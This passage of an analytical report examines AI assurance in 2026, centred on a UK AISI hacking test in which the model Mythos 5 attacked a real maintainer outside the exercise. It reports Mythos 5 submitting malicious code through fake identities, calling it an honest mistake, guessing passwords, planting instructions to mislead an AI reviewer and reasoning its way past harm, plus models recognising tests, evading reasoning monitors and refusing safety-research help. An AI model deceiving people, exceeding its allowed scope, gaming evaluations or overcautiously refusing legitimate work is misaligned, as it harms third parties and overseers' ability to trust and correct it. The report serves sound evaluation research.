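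Some vendors' own assessments cover more of what happens inside the company than outside assessments do. Anthropic devotes much of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, to misalignment, including how it monitors internal use and what it reviews before staff get a new model. It argues that the kinds of misalignment it already knows about, and kinds that appear only in particular contexts, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. If so, outsiders have had the least access to the setting where these kinds of misalignment are more dangerous.

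Anthropic has also published simulations, run in the summer of 2026, that tested agents for harmful behaviour. The agents were built on models from six developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. A company that wanted to hide misalignment would not run such tests, although testing rivals' models can be good publicity.

Outsiders have also begun to simulate internal use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It found no confirmed sabotage, though two Anthropic models often refused to help with safety research. A simulated company is still a poor substitute for a real one, which is part of the case for the embedded assessors that Anthropic and OpenAI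 let in later in 2026.

Voluntary assurance also misses companies that choose not to take part. Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had engaged with outside assessors less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic, and they knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. The complaint about coverage is therefore weak if it concerns which dangers the leading companies study, but much stronger if it concerns the industry as a whole or what outsiders can see inside any one company.

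### The Mythos 5 incident

Leniency is hard to measure because a vendor and an outsider seldom investigate the same behaviour. One exception came after an AISI test went wrong in July 2026.

UK AISI tested how well models could hack by giving them "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It deliberately gave the models internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. UK AISI found that models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

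XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After trying the permitted methods and failing, Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for software the target network might use. It chose a project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It evaded GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account, submitted a change containing malicious code and emailed the maintainer to urge approval. It also used fake identities to add pressure.

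Another programmer read the change and warned that it was malicious. Mythos 5 described the problem as an honest mistake, appeared to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the change, and the model kept trying until the run reached its length limit. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. Some of the exercises contained errors that put the intended solution off limits, and The Record reports that AISI admitted its design had enabled the incident "to some degree". The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no hacking safeguards had attacked real targets. Those conditions explain how Mythos 5 was able to attack a stranger, but not why it did so when its task was to break into a simulated network.

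### What each investigation established

Anthropic and AISI published their investigations on 23 October, and Anthropic's does not look lenient. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic examined the nine of AISI's 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model went out of bounds, and acknowledged that the model's actions had affected real people and organisations. In six of the eight less serious runs, XenoSpectrum reports, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. In five it tried to plant instructions to mislead an AI reviewing its code. Anthropic considered the worst run about as serious as an earlier incident of its own, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software.

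AISI also ran an experiment. When a long task fills a model's working memory, software replaces the record so far with a summary, and the model continues from there. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. In parallel, they asked it directly whether an attack would do harm.

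Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking. With 16 facts, it continued in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on how the researchers worded the question.

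When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 90 per cent of its answers it cited a file that programmers commonly add when they code with Claude. In 12 per cent it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons supported a conclusion that would let the model finish its task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no access to training details that could confirm this.

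The gap between a model's answers and its actions also matters for what assessments cover. An assessor who only asked Mythos 5 about right and wrong would have been reassured, but the fault appeared during long, difficult tasks. Brundage and colleagues had found that assessments usually cover only single uses of a model.

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it didn't.

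| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
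| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 seems to have refrained from attacking mostly because an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might score much worse, so a perfect score can result from limited capability as well as from good behaviour.

Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their comparisons and that Anthropic's newer models behaved far better, but they disagreed about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that their alignment was being tested.

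Anthropic's explanation favours its newer products, but Anthropic also knows how it trained them, and AISI does not. AISI had an interest too, because its design is less to blame if Mythos 5 had less excuse for attacking. The two organisations discussed their findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate inquiries would be. Both asked METR for independent reviews of the incidents they had investigated.

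Anthropic's search for other incidents better illustrates what an outside reader adds. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling records for METR, it found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth case, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search by Anthropic, of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. The original error was more likely due to haste than leniency, and Anthropic disclosed it, but the company found it only because it had to prepare the records for METR.

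The disagreement over newer models resembles METR's dispute with Anthropic over how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In both cases Anthropic disclosed damaging facts but interpreted the uncertain ones more favourably. Two disputes with one company don't show that vendors across the industry do the same, and companies that give fewer outsiders access have fewer disputes to count.

### Evaluation awareness

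A model shows evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, a pass is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the 100 simulated exercises. When they asked it afterwards about the exercise's purpose, it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45 per cent of the time. Anthropic's newer models mentioned the possibility much more often, and those are the models that behaved well.

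OpenAI has reported a similar trend. According to its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An assessor who suspects a model of behaving well only for the test would normally read its reasoning to find out, but that check is also weaker if the model can mislead whoever reads it.

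Anthropic tries to look beyond a model's written reasoning by using tools that interpret its internal activity. In 43 per cent of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, it found that an internal sense of being tested was connected to something the model chose to do. The figure was 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card contains little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, readers cannot judge how far to discount the results.

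Using the numbers from the drone example, 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsound, and a test passes 95 per cent of sound systems and 20 per cent of unsound ones. If half of the unsound systems can recognise any test of this kind and behave well until it ends, about 855 sound systems still pass, but the number of unsound systems that pass rises from 20 to 60. The chance that a system that passes is unsound then rises from 2.3 to 6.6 per cent.

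A second test barely helps, because the systems that recognised the first one recognise the second. The chance falls only to 6.0 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent in the original example, and further tests of the same kind do not lower it. The operator, with a threshold of 9.1 per cent, would still accept. The certifier and the affected public, with thresholds of 2 and 1 per cent, would have accepted at 0.5 per cent but should now refuse, however many such tests the system passes.

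Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, since AISI was simulating everything. The model might have shown more restraint on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise assessors to take such misbehaviour seriously. Mythos 5 attacked real people while asserting that they were simulated, and OpenAI has found that in 0.76 per cent of real use inside the company, models stated that they were in a simulation.

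### Findings that changed releases and findings that did not

Bad results sometimes change what a company sells. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted users because of its abilities in biology and hacking, and OpenAI replaced an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's biosecurity tests. Both decisions were about how people might misuse the models.

Anthropic's decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from the public is a less clear case. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic described the model as both its best-aligned and probably the one with the greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, whose skill takes climbers to more dangerous places. The company seems to have worried more about the model's power than about its aims.

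Findings about misalignment have mostly changed procedures. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting it work widely as an agent inside the company. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic improved its containment and monitoring and drew up practices for outside evaluators. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk, citing the uncertainty the incidents created. METR's October review of OpenAI's internal monitoring also led OpenAI to monitor more of its own models' activity.

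There is no sign that any of these findings delayed a release. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was still analysing the incidents. The system card for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, is dated the next day. Anthropic published its analysis of its own incidents on 9 September and of AISI's on 23 October, so Mythos 5.1 was in use before the company had finished explaining what went wrong with Mythos 5.

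The fault was not new to Anthropic either. Its risk report on Mythos Preview had warned that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier system cards had described both alignment problems behind the incidents: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had therefore looked for the right problem, found it and described it fairly in public, then released Mythos 5 with the problem still there. This is the best evidence for the complaint about effect, because a company can delay a model even when it cannot remove a fault, which is harder than finding one.

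OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises the same question. UK AISI tested the model before release. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made more unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and AISI published its result on 28 September. If OpenAI had the result before the release, it went ahead anyway. OpenAI could fairly reply that AISI had switched off safeguards designed to block such attacks, and that Astra's reasoning usually identified the environment as a simulation. But customers who adopted the model in its first three weeks had not seen the finding.

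AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Jones reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute, and it happened about four weeks after AISI published its account of the July incident. This could have been retaliation for bad publicity, but American policy may be the real explanation, since Anthropic said that only American organisations could use the model at first and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI had tested the model by the time it published its October investigation. Either way, a public body with its own budget needed the cooperation of a company or a foreign government to test a model before release.

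### Whether another audience would do better

Operators have their own reasons to overlook misalignment. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy treated imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. Commercial customers want agents that finish difficult jobs without asking for help. If AISI is right that training for task completion encouraged Mythos 5's convenient reasoning, customers and vendors have been rewarding the same trait. An operator might never learn that an agent succeeded by deceiving a third party, though it would soon notice one that gave up too easily.

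Certifiers would do better on one part of the problem, the security of test networks. All four incidents in Anthropic's own evaluations happened because an outside partner had misconfigured a test network, giving models internet access they were not supposed to have. Anthropic blamed poor operational security as well as the models' alignment. An auditor could check such a network against a written requirement and record the result, and a colleague could repeat the check. But certifiers have no comparable requirement for motivated reasoning, and a company with perfectly sealed test networks could still sell a model that misbehaves once a customer connects it to the internet.

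The affected public did unexpectedly well in July. A programmer with no role in the test spotted the malicious code, and the maintainer never approved it. They succeeded because the attack happened in public and took a form they already knew how to examine. If Mythos 5 had attacked a private system through an unknown flaw, the system's owner might have had no warning. Such owners also have no reason to ask a vendor for evidence about misalignment until an incident affects them.

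A government assessor such as AISI answers to none of these groups directly. AISI produced detailed evidence about how Mythos 5 justified attacking the maintainer, a stranger, but it had also exposed the maintainer to that attack to measure hacking ability realistically. Independence from the vendor removed one motive for carelessness, but AISI still had its own interest in realistic tests. It has since stopped giving models internet access in these tests.

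### Failures that no change of audience would cure

Some of the failures described here come from incentives. A vendor decides whether to wait for an investigation before releasing the next model, whether outsiders can see its internal models, and whether customers learn about a bad result before they buy. Someone other than the vendor could make these decisions differently without any scientific advance.

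Other failures would remain no matter who controlled the assurance. UK AISI explains that testing alignment is a much harder scientific problem than testing capability, because the test has to show what a model will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave, not just what it can do. AISI had no stake in sales of Claude, could read the models' full reasoning and ran hundreds of trials, but still could not say whether Anthropic's newer models were better aligned or merely better at recognising tests. A regulator with the power to ban the models would have faced the same uncertainty.

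Monitoring has a similar weakness. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A monitor accountable to the public would have read the same misleading text. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that much of their evidence is what the models wrote about themselves, which nobody knows how to verify, and that all of it comes from hacking exercises. That leaves open how the same models behave when they handle money or run experiments.

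The two kinds of failure can overlap. AISI could not test its theory about training because it lacked details of how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic could at least try to measure how evaluation awareness changes behaviour, as cheema asks. A vendor with more reason to answer these questions would probably spend more on them. Even with money and access, it might not be possible to build a test that a capable model cannot recognise.

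Until such a test exists, whether a system is released after an inconclusive result depends largely on who decides. In the example above, a system that passed every available test still had a 6 per cent chance of being unsound. The vendor, whose threshold was 33 per cent, would release it, while an audience with a threshold of 1 per cent would keep it off the market until someone found a better test.
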